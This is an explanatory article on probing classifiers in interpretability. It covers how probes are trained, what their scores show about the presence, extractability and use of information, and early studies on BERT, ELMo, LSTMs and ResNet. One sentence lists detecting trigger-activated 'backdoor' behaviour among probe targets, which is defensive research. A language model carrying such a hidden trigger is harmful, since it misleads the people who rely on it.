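# What "probing" means in neural network interpretability, and what a probe result is evidence of

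## What a probe is and what its score could mean

Probing a neural network means training a small separate model, the probe, to predict some property of an input from the numbers the network computes while processing that input. The property might be the tense of a sentence, the object in a photograph or the truth of a statement. Interpretability researchers, who study what happens inside networks, treat the probe's accuracy as evidence about what those numbers contain. *Probing artificial neural networks* (Ivanova, Hewitt and Zaslavsky, 2021) traces the method to neuroscience, where researchers had trained similar models to predict from recordings of brain activity what a person was looking at.

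It is easy to train a probe and report its accuracy, but harder to say what that accuracy is evidence of, because researchers have drawn quite different conclusions from the same kind of score.

### Layers and activations

A neural network turns its input into a list of numbers, and each layer computes a new list from the previous one, using weights learned in training. The list at a given layer is the activation for that input, which many papers call the representation. Its length is the same for every input. In the base version of BERT, a language model that Google released in 2018, an activation has 768 numbers, so it can be treated as a point in a 768-dimensional space.

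Most current language models are transformers. A transformer splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and computes one activation per token at every layer. Each layer has an attention part, which moves information between tokens, and a multi-layer perceptron or MLP, which works on each token separately. Both add their results to what is already there:

activation at layer l = activation at layer l − 1 + attention output + MLP output

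This running sum is the residual stream. Because layers add to it, information an early layer wrote can remain many layers later, whether or not later layers use it. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, call this "leftover" information. It is one reason a probe can succeed on a property that plays no part in the network's output.

### The procedure

Suppose a researcher wants to know whether a language model's activations carry the tense of a sentence. Zhu, Wang and colleagues (2022), in *On the data requirements of probing*, ran this test on several networks. The steps are these:

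1. Freeze the network. The researcher fixes its weights, so that nothing in the later steps can alter it. The probe's own weights are the only thing that learning changes.
2. Collect activations. Each sentence goes through the network once, and the researcher stores the activation at a chosen layer, either at one token (often the last) or as an average over all tokens.
3. Label them. Each stored activation gets the correct value of the property, here "past" or "present". The labels come from outside the network, for instance from human annotators.
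4. Train a classifier on some of the labelled activations. Its only input is the activation. It has no access to the sentence.
5. Test the classifier on held-out activations, which played no part in its training, and report the accuracy.

The last step matters because a classifier that only adds up weighted coordinates can fit almost any labelling of 769 activations with 768 coordinates each, including a random one, so accuracy on a small training set means nothing. Zhu and colleagues found that common probing datasets range from a few hundred examples to more than 100,000. They also warn that a gap of around half a percentage point between two probes may not be a real difference, so collecting more data may not confirm it.

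*Probing Classifiers* (Belinkov, 2021), a survey of the method, provides the standard notation. The network is a function f that maps an input x to an output, and its activation for x at layer l is f_l(x). The probe is a second function g that maps f_l(x) to a prediction of a property z. In Belinkov's example, f classifies a text as positive or negative, while g predicts the part of speech of its words. The score depends on f, g, the dataset used to train f, and the dataset used to train and test g. Changing the probe or the probing dataset may therefore change the score even if the network stays the same.

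Belinkov also asks how to interpret a score such as 87.8. If 85% of the test sentences are in the present tense, a rule that always answers "present" scores 85, so the probe has added very little. On a balanced dataset, the same rule scores 50. Researchers have since devised stricter comparisons, such as control tasks with random labels. Two other limits have no such remedy. The researcher must choose the property z in advance, usually based on the annotated data available. The result also holds for only one trained network, and a network of the same design trained on different data may differ.

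### Linear probes, MLP probes and directions

A linear probe multiplies each coordinate of the activation by a weight and adds up the results. Writing h for the activation f_l(x), with coordinates h₁ to h_d, the score is

s = w₁h₁ + w₂h₂ + … + w_d h_d + b

where the weights w and the constant b are what the probe learns. For a property with two values, such as singular and plural, the probe answers "plural" when s is above zero. The usual version is logistic regression, which converts s into a probability, 1/(1 + e^(−s)), and picks w and b so that the correct labels in the training set come out as probable as possible. With more than two values, each value has its own weights and the highest score wins.

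The weights w have as many entries as the activation, so they form a vector in the same space, which researchers call a direction. Moving an activation along w raises the score steadily, while moving it at right angles to w leaves the score unchanged. A successful linear probe therefore gives both an accuracy and a candidate for where in the space the property lies. As *Why Linear Interpretability Works* (2026) points out, researchers also add such directions to a network's activations to steer its output.

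An MLP probe puts one or more hidden layers between the activation and the score, which lets it learn rules that no weighted sum can express. For example, if an activation has two coordinates, each +1 or −1, and the property is whether they have the same sign, a linear probe can classify at most three of the four combinations correctly, because it divides the plane with a straight line. An MLP probe with a handful of hidden units can classify all four. MLP probes are typically small, and Zhu and colleagues used one with 20 hidden units.

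The argument for linear probes is that a more flexible probe may compute the property itself. *The Knowing-Saying Gap* (2026), a study of whether activations reveal errors in a model's reasoning, used logistic regression because a non-linear classifier could reach high accuracy with a complicated boundary that matches no direction in the activations. However, a linear probe scores badly on properties like the sign comparison above, even though the activation determines them completely.

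### Presence, extractability and use

A high score may support any of three claims. Presence is the claim that some method can recover the property from the activations. Extractability is the claim that the property is easy to recover, so that a simple probe or a small amount of data is enough. Use is the claim that the network's output depends on the information the probe recovers.

Early papers often did not say which of these they meant. Belinkov's survey collects examples of their wording and remarks that such terms often appear "without precise definitions". His own 2017 study with colleagues on translation networks used the classifier's accuracy as a proxy for the "quality" of the representations. Conneau and colleagues wrote in 2018 that a successful classifier shows that the network stores "readable" tense information, and Ettinger and colleagues had tested for "extractability" in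 2016. Interpretations of low scores were also unclear. Adi and colleagues (2017) first concluded from a failed classifier that the property was not encoded, then corrected this in the same sentence to say that it was not encoded in a useful way. The correction changes a claim about presence into one closer to extractability, which also hints at use.

The weakest of these claims is that the information is present in the layer. Each layer computes its activations from the layer before, so a sufficiently powerful probe could recover from an early layer anything that a probe can recover from the whole of a late one, if only by doing the computation of the layers in between. Ivanova and colleagues report that neuroscientists call this problem "decoding from the retina". Signals in the eye are enough to identify an object, but nobody infers that the retina recognises objects. If there is no limit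 on the probe's complexity, a high score is little evidence of what the network has computed by that layer.

A low score also doesn't show that the information is absent, because the probe may be too simple or its training may have failed. *When Answer Decodability Is Not a Decision* (2026) examines when a model's answer becomes recoverable from its activations. Some of its probes did not train reliably under one protocol, and the paper does not count this as evidence that the information was missing.

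Extractability, or how easily a probe can recover a property, is more informative than presence because it can differ between layers even when presence cannot. Belinkov thinks absolute claims about "quality" are hard to defend, but that probing with good controls and metrics can support relative claims about extractability. Many neuroscientists use only linear probes for a related reason. They consider a weighted sum a fair approximation of what the next brain region could extract. Ivanova and colleagues think this approximation is imperfect for artificial networks, where most steps between layers are non-linear. The next layer may still be able to extract information that only an MLP probe can recover.

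Comparisons between properties need more care than comparisons between layers. In experiments on wav2vec2-base, a speech model, *Beyond Decodability* (2026) reports that a probe identified the speaker with 94.5% balanced accuracy (accuracy averaged over the classes) and the speech sound with 70.3%. The higher score for speaker identity does not mean that it accounts for more of the activation. To measure this, Ivanova and colleagues recommend predicting the activation from the properties and calculating how much of its variation each property explains. A probe may also rely on a different property that is correlated with the one being tested. For example, a probe for grammatical category may rely mainly on the identity of the word, because most words nearly always belong to one category.

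Information in a network's activations explains the network's behaviour only if the network uses it. Harding (2023), in *Operationalising Representation in Natural Language Processing*, a philosophical account of what it takes for a network to represent something, gives a hypothetical case in which BERT wrongly judges the sentence "John danced waltzes across the room" ungrammatical. A researcher suggests that BERT has taken "waltzes" for a verb. If a probe returned "verb" at that word, the result would be consistent with this explanation but would not establish it, because the judgement might not depend on that information. Harding therefore states two separate conditions, that the activations carry information about the property and that the network uses this information to perform its task. Belinkov observes that early probing work largely assumed the second.

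### A worked example

A probe's score cannot show whether the network uses the information the probe finds. For example, a very small network might have an activation with two coordinates, (a, b), each +1 or −1 and independent of each other. The coordinate b is +1 when the subject of the sentence is plural and −1 when singular. The network's output is the sign of a, so b has no effect on it.

| Subject | Activation (a, b) | Probe's answer | Output | Output with b set to 0 |
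|---|---|---|---|---|
| plural | (+1, +1) | plural | + | + |
| singular | (+1, −1) | singular | + | + |
| plural | (−1, +1) | plural | − | − |
| singular | (−1, −1) | singular | − | − |

A linear probe with weight 0 on a and weight 1 on b is right every time, so the property is present and very easy to extract. But setting b to zero changes no output on any input, so the network does not use b.

A second network could have the same activations but a different last step, which outputs the sign of b. The probe's training data would be the same, so the probe and its score of 100% would be too, but now the output would depend only on b. The two networks differ only after the layer where the researcher collected the activations, and the researcher uses nothing after that layer to train or test the probe, so even a better probe couldn't distinguish them. To distinguish them, the researcher has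 to change the activation and observe the output.

The example is simple because a and b are independent. *Probing Classifiers Are Unreliable for Concept Removal and Detection* (Kumar, Tan and Sharma, 2022) analyses a similar case in which one coordinate represents a person's profession, which the network uses, and the other represents gender, which it does not use. The paper proves that when the two are correlated in the training data, a probe for gender can also put weight on the profession coordinate, even if the gender coordinate alone would give perfect accuracy. The probe's direction then combines both coordinates, so removing it also damages the profession information the network needs.

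A probe that is right when the network's output is wrong does not necessarily reveal hidden knowledge. *Decodable In-Context State and Model Output Across Training* (2026) gives an example. Suppose a network scores two candidate answers and outputs the one with the higher score. The first answer always scores 2, and the second scores 1 when it is correct and 0 when it is not. The network therefore always gives the first answer, and a probe on the layer below is right every time the network is wrong. But the information is not lost on the way to the output, because it can still be read from the second score.

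The separation is rarely this clear in real networks. *Decodability is Not Causality* (Tiwari, Davis and colleagues, 2026) splits a truth probe's direction in the language model Gemma-2-9B-Instruct into component features. Removing 16 features that were important for the probe but not especially for the output changed 6% of the model's true-or-false answers. Removing 16 that ranked highly for both changed 13%, and removing 16 random ones changed 1%.

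### What researchers have probed for

Researchers have probed image-recognition networks for object categories, and speech models for the speaker's identity and speech sounds. In language models they have looked for parts of speech, tense, sentence length and whole syntactic trees. *Implicit Representations of Meaning in Neural Language Models* (2021) used probes to recover the state of a described situation, such as whether a chest in a story is empty. Others have looked for the board position in Othello-GPT, a network trained on lists of moves from the game Othello. More recent targets include the truth of a statement, the correct answer when the model outputs a wrong one, "backdoor" behaviour that a trigger sets off, and signs that a benchmark's questions were in the model's training data.

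## The first probing studies, 2015 to 2019

Between 2015 and 2019, several research groups began to train classifiers on network activations, for different purposes and under different names. Morger (2019), in *What are probing tasks in NLP?*, gives "diagnostic classifiers", "auxiliary classifier" and "decoding" as other names for probing. Neuroscientists also use "decoding" to mean predicting information from recordings of brain activity. In both fields, a classifier's success doesn't show whether later stages of processing use the information it predicts.

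### Finer evaluation of embeddings

The first studies examined embeddings, which are vectors that represent words or sentences and serve as input to other systems. Researchers usually judged an embedding by how well a system using it did on a practical task, such as sentiment classification. The result did not show which properties of the words or sentences the embedding preserved. Belinkov names Köhn (2015) and Gupta and colleagues (2015) as perhaps the first to train classifiers on word embeddings to find this out. Their classifiers predicted morphological, syntactic and semantic properties. The embeddings were static, meaning that a word has the same vector in every sentence. These papers therefore evaluated an input to other systems rather than the processing inside a network, and the question of whether a network used the properties hardly arose.

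In 2016 Ettinger, Elgohary and Resnik applied the idea to sentence embeddings, in order to assess what semantic information they contained. In the same year Adi, Kermany and colleagues (2016), in *Fine-grained Analysis of Sentence Embeddings Using Auxiliary Prediction Tasks*, tested for more basic properties. An auxiliary prediction task, in their sense, is a classification problem about one isolated aspect of a sentence, with the sentence's vector as the input. They used three:

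- Length. The probe receives the sentence vector and picks one of eight ranges for the number of words. Always picking the commonest range scores 20.1%.
- Word content. The probe receives the sentence vector and the vector of one word, and answers whether the sentence contains that word. Chance is 50%.
- Word order. The probe receives the sentence vector and the vectors of two words from the sentence, and answers which came first. Chance is again 50%.

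The probe was an MLP with one hidden layer, and its training sentences came from Wikipedia. In the word-content task, when Adi and colleagues took the wrong words at random from the whole corpus, the probe tended to memorise which words were usually right answers and ignore the sentence. They therefore took each wrong word from the right answers for other sentences.

The study compared two ways of making a sentence vector. One averages the vectors of the words. The other uses an LSTM, a recurrent network that reads a sentence word by word and updates its activation at each step. The final activation serves as the sentence vector, and a second LSTM, the decoder, learns to reproduce the sentence from it. Probes on LSTM vectors with enough dimensions were 82% to 87% accurate on sentence length, and probes on the largest LSTM vectors were 91% accurate on word order.

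The averaged word vectors did better than Adi and colleagues expected. Probes predicted sentence length from them with 45% to 65% accuracy, although averaging isn't designed to record the number of words. Replacing every word with a random one lowered accuracy only slightly, so the probe was not relying mainly on words typical of long sentences. The explanation is the vector's norm, or distance from zero. If word vectors behave like independent random vectors centred on zero, the squared norm of an average of n of them shrinks in proportion to 1/n, so the average for a 16-word sentence is about half as far from zero as the average for a 4-word sentence. An MLP probe can approximate this norm, which a weighted sum of coordinates cannot compute.

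Probes on averaged word vectors also reached 70% accuracy on word order, even though the average is the same whatever order the words are in. When Adi and colleagues retrained the probe on the two word vectors alone, without the sentence vector, its accuracy fell by only about three points. Most of its success therefore came from the tendency of some English words to come before others. Removing the LSTM sentence vectors caused a large drop, so those vectors did carry information about the order of words in the particular sentence.

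Adi and colleagues concluded that the two methods encode different properties to different degrees. Their comparisons support this as a claim about what a probe can extract from the vectors, but not as a claim about what the network uses. When the researchers shuffled the words of each sentence, probes on the LSTM vectors did almost as well as before on all three tasks, but the decoder's BLEU score, which measures how closely its output matches the original sentence, fell from 32.5 to 8.2. The vectors still carried a good deal of information about which words the sentence contained and in what order, but the decoder could no longer reproduce the sentence from them.

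### Measuring layers

Alain and Bengio (2016), in *Understanding intermediate layers using linear classifier probes*, used the word "probe" for a linear classifier attached to one layer of an image-recognition network. They compared probes to thermometers that measure the temperature at many places at once. Like those thermometers, probes give readings on the same scale at every layer, and taking the readings does not affect the network.

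Alain and Bengio's probes predicted the same classes that the network had learned to predict, so they addressed a different question from the one about embeddings. The network's designers already knew that it could classify images, and the probes measured how well a linear classifier could do the same from each layer's activations. Training a linear probe also can't get stuck in a false optimum, so a high error is less likely to come from a failure of training. Alain and Bengio thought it was premature to use probes with several layers, which lack this guarantee.

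Alain and Bengio (2016) illustrate what a probe measures with a picture of a lion. A computer can display the image file as a photograph or as a page of hexadecimal digits. The digits contain at least as much information, but a person who needed to escape from the lion could only use the photograph in time. Similarly, the data processing inequality implies that a network's layers cannot add information about the lion, but they can make the information easier to use. A fall in probe error from one layer to the next is therefore evidence that the information has become easier to extract.

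The main experiment used ResNet-50, a network that sorts ImageNet photographs into 1,000 classes. Each of its 16 blocks adds its output to its input, and Alain and Bengio placed a probe after each addition. They reduced each channel (one type of feature, computed at every position in the image) to a single number, its average over the whole image, because the activations at these points contain so many numbers.

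| Point in the network | Channels | Probe error |
|---|---|---|
| Input image | 3 | 0.99 |
| add_1 | 256 | 0.94 |
| add_3 | 256 | 0.88 |
| add_7 | 512 | 0.76 |
| add_8 | 1,024 | 0.77 |
| add_13 | 1,024 | 0.51 |
| add_14 | 2,048 | 0.41 |
| add_16 | 2,048 | 0.31 |

The error falls at nearly every step, which surprised Alain and Bengio because training pushes only the last layer to make the classes linearly separable. The number of channels is a possible confound, because later probes have more values to work with, but it does not explain the whole trend. The error falls from 0.77 to 0.51 between add_8 and add_13, where the number of channels stays the same, and hardly changes between add_7 and add_8, where the number doubles. The error at the input is less informative, because if the researchers averaged the input in the same way, that probe had only the mean amount of each of three colours.

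In a smaller experiment, Alain and Bengio showed that probe error can fall from layer to layer without any training. They put probes throughout a small network for recognising handwritten digits (the MNIST dataset) while its weights were still random. The error fell from 8% on the image itself to 2% further up the network, with the largest improvement at the first ReLU, a step that replaces negative numbers with zero. Random features followed by a non-linear step can make classes easier to separate, so a low error at some layer is not in itself evidence that training produced it. After training, the error fell at almost every point in the network.

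Alain and Bengio also used probes to diagnose a fault. They built a 128-layer network, deliberately too deep to train normally, and added a connection that carried the input past the first half. The network then trained, but the probes found no useful signal in the first half, and Alain and Bengio concluded that this half remained unused. Unlike their other conclusions, this one is about what the network uses, and it rests on a low score from linear probes, which would also miss information in a non-linear form. The conclusion is plausible because the input could bypass the first half. They could have tested it directly by removing the first half's contribution and checking whether the output changed.

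This design comes closer than the embedding studies to showing what the network uses, because the last step of such a network is itself a linear classifier for the same classes. A linear probe on the last activation therefore has the same form as the operation the network performs on it, and the network could extract whatever the probe can. This does not hold at earlier layers, where a linear probe may predict the class from add_8 using quite different features of that activation from the ones the network uses to produce its output.

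### Testing a hypothesis about an algorithm

Hupkes, Veldhoen and Zuidema (2017), at the University of Amsterdam, wanted to know how a network arrives at its answers. In *Visualisation and 'Diagnostic Classifiers' Reveal how Recurrent and Recursive Neural Networks Process Hierarchical Structure*, they trained networks to evaluate arithmetic expressions with nested brackets. They chose arithmetic because every part of an expression has an exact meaning, so they could write down what a given procedure should have stored at each step. The network they probed was a gated recurrent unit (GRU), a recurrent network like the LSTM, with an activation of only 15 numbers. It read an expression one symbol at a time and output the expression's value at the end.

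Hupkes and colleagues described two procedures that the network might follow. The recursive strategy works out each pair of brackets separately. Whenever a new bracket opens, it sets aside the result so far, along with the operator that will later combine it with the new part. The cumulative strategy adds or subtracts each number as it arrives, keeping a running total for the whole expression. To do this, it has to track what they call the mode, which is whether the next number should be added or subtracted given all the minus signs in front of the brackets around it.

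Take the expression (5 − ((2 − 3) + 7)), whose value is −1.

| Read so far | Recursive: value in the current brackets | Recursive: set aside | Cumulative: running total |
|---|---|---|---|
| (5 | 5 | nothing | 5 |
| (5 − ((2 | 2 | 5, minus | 3 |
| (5 − ((2 − 3 | −1 | 5, minus | 6 |
| (5 − ((2 − 3) + 7 | 6 | 5, minus | −1 |
| (5 − ((2 − 3) + 7)) | −1 | nothing | −1 |

After "3", the recursive strategy has −1, the value of 2 − 3. The cumulative strategy has 6, because subtracting 2 − 3 from 5 means subtracting 2 and adding 3. Both strategies end with the same value, so correct answers don't show which one the network uses. The network's activations might show this, because the strategies have different intermediate values.

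A diagnostic classifier is a probe that tests this kind of prediction. Hupkes and colleagues recorded the GRU's activation after every symbol and trained one probe to predict the recursive value at each step, another to predict the running total, and a third to predict the mode. They used linear probes so that the probes would not do the arithmetic themselves. They had first plotted the activations of individual units and found some that seemed to follow the mode, but this method misses anything that the network spreads over several units.

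On 5,000 expressions with nine numbers each, the cumulative probe's predictions had a correlation of 0.95 with the correct running totals. The correlation for the recursive probe was 0.52. Probing also recovered the mode with 98% to 100% accuracy for expressions of up to five numbers and 93% for nine. Hupkes and colleagues concluded that the GRU gets its answers by roughly following the cumulative strategy.

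Hupkes and colleagues also reported where the cumulative strategy did not fit. The probes did well on expressions that nest to the left, such as (((5 − 2) − 3) + 7), but badly on ones that nest to the right, such as (5 − (2 − (3 + 7))). If the network followed the strategy, right-nesting expressions should be easier, if anything, because their closing brackets all come at the end and the network would never have to restore an earlier mode. The probe's predictions also changed smoothly at every symbol, whereas the true running total stays constant until the next number arrives. They suggest that the network combines information more gradually than their procedure does.

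This conclusion is about use, meaning how the network produces its output, and comparing two probes supports it better than a single high score would. Both probes had the same form and received the same activations, so a difference between their scores is unlikely to come from the power of the probe. However, the low score for the recursive strategy is evidence only against a version of it whose values a linear probe can recover. The high score for the cumulative strategy shows that the running total is easy to extract in the middle of an expression, but the network might still compute its answer from something correlated with that total.

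An intervention could test whether the GRU relies on the running total. If it does, changing the activation after "3" so that the total becomes 8 instead of 6 should change the final answer from −1 to 1. Hupkes and colleagues did not try this. In 2018, Giulianelli and colleagues, whom Belinkov cites, did alter a network's activations, in one of the first attempts to establish causation rather than just correlation.

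### Inventories of linguistic properties

Most probing studies of the period examined language networks for a list of grammatical properties. An early one, *Does String-Based Neural MT Learn Source Syntax?* (Shi, Padhi and Knight, 2016), tested whether the encoder of a neural translation system, the part that reads the source sentence, learns syntax as a by-product. Older translation systems often worked with explicit syntax, whereas a neural system receives only a string of words and learns to produce another. According to Morger, Shi and colleagues used two networks, one translating English into French and the other English into German. They ran 10,000 sentences with five kinds of syntactic label through the encoders and trained a logistic regression for each label. They concluded that the encoder captures both local and global syntax, and that different layers store different kinds.

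Shi and colleagues used the word "learn" in their title, but they tested whether a linear probe could extract the labels, not whether the translation depended on them. A probe can also predict some of these labels without much syntax. For example, if the same verbs occur in the training and test sentences, a probe can predict tense by learning which verb forms are past and ignoring the structure of the sentence. Other researchers later wrote that it was unclear whether Shi and colleagues had prevented this. A follow-up, *Encodings of Source Syntax* (2020), compared translation encoders with a parser based on a probabilistic grammar. The parser was less accurate overall but often did well on sentences where the networks did badly. High accuracy on syntactic labels therefore does not imply that a network has learned the same syntax as a conventional parser.

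Conneau, Kruszewski and colleagues (2018) made the remark about tense in *What you can cram into a single vector*, where they set out to make probing systematic. They define a probing task as a classification problem about a simple linguistic property of a sentence. Each of their ten tasks had 100,000 training sentences, with equal numbers in each class. In the tense task, no target verb form appeared in both the training and the test sentences. They used an MLP as the probe in case an encoder stored a property non-linearly.

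The table gives the accuracy for three kinds of sentence vector. The first is an average of word vectors. The second comes from an LSTM-based encoder with random weights, and the third comes from the same design after training on English–French translation. Both encoders started from the same separately trained word vectors.

| Task | Majority class | Word average | Untrained encoder | Translation encoder |
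|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sentence length | 20.0 | 66.6 | 73.3 | 80.1 |
| Which of 1,000 words occurs | 0.5 | 91.6 | 88.8 | 58.3 |
| Two adjacent words swapped? | 50.0 | 50.8 | 70.6 | 73.7 |
| Depth of the syntax tree | 17.9 | 37.1 | 46.2 | 51.7 |
| Sequence of main phrases | 5.0 | 68.1 | 71.8 | 81.9 |
| Tense of the main verb | 50.0 | 89.1 | 89.2 | 89.5 |
| Number of the subject | 50.0 | 82.1 | 85.8 | 90.3 |
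| Number of the object | 50.0 | 79.8 | 81.9 | 89.1 |
| One word replaced by another? | 50.0 | 54.2 | 73.3 | 73.2 |
| Two clauses in the wrong order? | 50.0 | 54.8 | 68.3 | 75.4 |

Conneau and colleagues concluded that trained encoders capture a wide range of properties, well above what the baselines capture. As the table shows, the margin is much larger on some tasks than on others. A probe on the translation encoder identifies the tense of the main verb 89.5% of the time, but a probe on a plain average of word vectors does nearly as well, because the main verb's tense was also the most common tense in 95.2% of the test sentences. A probe could therefore score well without any information about which verb is the main one. On the replaced-word task, training the encoder made no difference. Part of what the probes extract comes from the word vectors and part from the design of the encoder,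 and neither part is evidence of what the encoder learned from translation training.

An automatic parser supplied the labels for tree depth, main phrases, tense and number, and it made mistakes. One of the encoders had learned to output the same parser's trees, and on most of these tasks it scored higher than the estimated share of correct labels. Conneau and colleagues thought this was because the encoder had learned the parser's errors. Its scores therefore measured how well a probe could predict the parser's labels, which did not always match the sentence's actual properties.

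The paper also compared probing scores with performance on practical tasks, across more than 40 kinds of sentence vector. The score for word content, one of the most superficial properties tested, correlated positively with performance on every practical task. Encoders trained to judge whether one sentence follows logically from another did best on the practical tasks, but translation encoders did better on most of the probing tasks. During translation training, most probing scores levelled off early while translation quality kept improving. These comparisons do not directly test whether the practical tasks use the probed information, because they compare whole encoders without changing the information in any of them. They do suggest that the properties that are easy to extract are not always the ones that make a vector useful.

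The term soon spread to slightly different tests. *Probing What Different NLP Tasks Teach Machines about Function Word Comprehension* (Kim, Patel and colleagues, 2019) introduced nine "probing tasks" about words such as "not", "without" and "but". In some, a classifier judges whether a single sentence is acceptable, much as in the tasks of Conneau and colleagues. Others are small comprehension tests in which the classifier judges whether the first sentence of a pair implies the second. To succeed, it must combine information from both sentences instead of reading one property from one vector.

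A sentence vector combines information from every word, so it is hard to tell whether a property of one phrase comes from that phrase or from clues elsewhere in the sentence. Tenney, Xia and colleagues (2019), in *What do you learn from context?*, therefore probed the activations of individual tokens, using a method called edge probing. The probe receives the activations for one or two stretches of the sentence and predicts a label for them. The name comes from treating the label as a graph edge that connects the two stretches. In "Mary pushed John", for example, the probe receives the activations for "pushed" and "Mary" and should predict that Mary is the one who pushes. Because it has no access to the other tokens, anything it extracts about the rest of the sentence must already be in the activations it receives.

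Tenney and colleagues trained MLP probes to predict eight kinds of label, from parts of speech to whether two expressions refer to the same person. They tested four networks, including BERT and the 2018 LSTM-based language model ELMo. They mainly compared these probes with ones that received only the network's initial vectors for the same words, before any context. The difference in performance measures what the network adds by processing the sentence.

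For ELMo, this difference was large on syntax and small on broader aspects of meaning. The F1 score (a combined measure of missed and wrong labels, with a maximum of 100) rose from 80.4 to 93.9 on grammatical relations between words, but only from 82.1 to 83.1 on attributes such as whether a participant is aware of an event. A set of difficult pronouns showed no gain. The largest version of BERT did improve on those pronouns, to 61.4 from 53.0 for its word vectors, although the scores on this set varied a good deal between runs. Tenney and colleagues concluded that these networks encode syntax more than higher-level semantics.

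One result seemed to contradict this. Classifying relations such as cause and effect is meant to require an understanding of meaning, yet ELMo raised the score from 55.7 to 77.8. Tenney and colleagues suspected that many of the relations could be identified from single words such as "caused". When they gave the word-only probe an unordered list of the sentence's words, it achieved more than 70% of ELMo's gain.

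They replaced ELMo's weights above the word vectors with random ones, and found that the learned weights accounted for over 70% of its average gain. They also let the word-only probe combine each word with its immediate neighbours. This closed 72% of the gap to ELMo, which means much of what ELMo adds is local context. But some of it comes from further away. On grammatical relations, ELMo's score fell by only seven points as the distance between the two words grew from zero to eight tokens, while the scores of probes with only local context fell rapidly.

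Tenney and colleagues draw a careful conclusion from these comparisons, that the better networks make details of sentence structure "easier to recover", and they measure how much easier relative to a stated baseline. The claim that the networks "encode syntax more than semantics" is stronger, because a small gain over the baseline can also mean that the word vectors already give most of the answer, or that the probe cannot extract information that is there. Neither claim implies that ELMo or BERT relies on syntactic relations when it predicts words.

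Edge probing recovers one relation at a time. Hewitt and Manning (2019), in *A Structural Probe for Finding Syntax in Word Representations*, asked whether a network's activations represent a whole syntax tree at once. In "the dog chased a cat", the verb "chased" is the root of the tree. "Dog" and "cat" are attached to it, and "the" and "a" are attached to those nouns. The distance between two words is the number of links on the path between them, which is 1 for "the" and "dog", 2 for "dog" and "cat", and 4 for "the" and "a". The structural probe learns a matrix B that transforms the activations so that geometric distances match these numbers. For words i and j with activations h_i and h_j, it predicts

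distance(i, j) = ‖B(h_i − h_j)‖²

where ‖ ‖² is the squared length of a vector. Training adjusts B to bring these predictions close to the distances in trees from an annotated corpus. A second probe of the same type predicts a word's depth, meaning its number of links from the root, as ‖Bh_i‖² with a different matrix.

Squaring the distance makes an exact match possible. If each link in the tree is a step of length 1 and all the steps are at right angles to each other, then by Pythagoras the squared distance between two words equals the number of links between them. In the example, with "chased" at zero, "dog" is one step away in one direction and "cat" is one step away in another, so their squared distance is 1 + 1 = 2, while their ordinary distance is about 1.4. This arrangement also gives the right depths, since the squared distance from zero is 1 for "dog" and 2 for "the".

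Hewitt and Manning found such transformations for ELMo and BERT but not for their baselines, and took this as evidence that entire syntax trees are implicit in the geometry of the activations. This claim is about what can be extracted from the activations. It is more specific than a list of accuracies can support, because a single matrix has to give suitable distances for every pair of words in every sentence. The baselines' failure also makes it less likely that the probe could produce trees from any set of vectors. The results do not show whether either network uses this geometry to produce its output.

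## Control tasks, random networks and selectivity

A probe can score well on a language task for two different reasons. The network may have computed the property, so that the probe only has to read it from the activations. Or the activations may merely preserve which words are in the sentence, and the probe may learn the task from its labelled examples. In the second case, the score is weak evidence of what the network has learned. Researchers have tried to distinguish these cases by training the same probe on a network with random weights, and by giving the probe a task that the network cannot have learned.

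### Probes on untrained networks

Alain and Bengio had found that a linear probe can classify digits well from the activations of an untrained network. Zhang and Bowman (2018), in *Language Modeling Teaches You More Syntax than Translation Does*, examined the same effect in LSTMs that process language. They trained LSTMs on four tasks, including translation and language modelling (predicting the next word), and left another with its initial random weights. They then used an MLP probe with 1,000 hidden units to predict each word's part of speech, out of 45 tags, from the LSTM's activation for that word. They repeated the test with only 10% and 1% of the probe's training sentences.

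The table gives accuracy for the better of the two LSTM layers. The second column is a baseline that ignores the network and assigns each word its most frequent tag in the probe's training data.

| Probe training data | Commonest tag for each word | Untrained LSTM | Best language model |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 89.9 | 93.8 | 97.0 |
| 10% | 88.6 | 90.6 | 96.1 |
| 1% | 81.8 | 74.5 | 94.8 |

With all the data, training the network improved the probe's accuracy by only about three points. With 1% of the data, the difference was 20 points, and the probe on the untrained LSTM did worse than the baseline. The pattern was similar for a harder set of 1,327 tags that describe how a word combines with the words around it. The probe scored 85.4% on the untrained LSTM and 93.1% on the trained one with all the data, and 62.0% and 83.9% with 1%.

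Zhang and Bowman thought that the probe on the untrained LSTM was memorising. An untrained LSTM mixes the current word's vector with those of its neighbours in a random but fixed way, so the activation still carries information about the words' identities. Given enough examples, a probe can memorise which tags go with which combinations of words. To test this, they trained probes to identify a neighbouring word from the activation. Probes did better at this on the untrained LSTM than on any trained one, but they recovered parts of speech more easily from the trained ones, especially when given few examples. This is good evidence that training the LSTM made parts of speech easier to extract, although the scores of probes trained on all the data hardly show it.

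Other researchers had found that probes predicted parts of speech better from the first layer of a translation network than from the second. Zhang and Bowman found the same difference in their untrained LSTM, which suggests that it comes from the network's design rather than from anything the network learned.

Wieting and Kiela (2019), in *No Training Required*, tested how well random encoders do on practical tasks such as sentiment classification. They used random weights to combine pretrained word vectors into sentence vectors of 4,096 numbers, and trained only a logistic regression on the result. Across ten tasks, the best random encoder scored an average of 1.7 points below InferSent, an encoder trained on labelled pairs of sentences. It scored 0.4 points above SkipThought, an encoder that took about a month to train, although SkipThought had the disadvantage of older word vectors.

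Like probing, these tasks train a simple classifier on frozen vectors, although they were not probing tasks. Wieting and Kiela's explanation, which also applies to probes, draws on a 1965 result by Cover. It implies that classes are more likely to be linearly separable after a non-linear mapping into a space with more dimensions. On a task of classifying questions by type, a plain combination of 300-dimensional word vectors scored 81.5%, and a random projection of the same vectors to 4,096 dimensions scored 88.8%. They conclude that a trained encoder should be compared with a random encoder of the same size. For the same reason, a probe on a large activation may outscore a probe on a small one even if neither network has learned anything about the property.

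*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) turns the comparison with random networks into a statistical test. The title refers to a 2009 demonstration in which neuroscientists put a dead salmon in a brain scanner and showed it photographs of people. The standard analysis, which did not correct for the many tests it ran, found regions of the salmon's brain that seemed to respond to the people's emotions. In the paper's equivalent for probing, a simple probe on a BERT with random weights predicts the sentiment of film reviews better than chance.

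The test compares the trained network with many copies whose weights are random. If B is the number of copies, and k of them give the probe a score at least as high as the trained network does, then

p = (1 + k) / (B + 1)

With 100 copies, the trained network must beat at least 96 to reach the usual 5% threshold, because 5/101 is just under 0.05.

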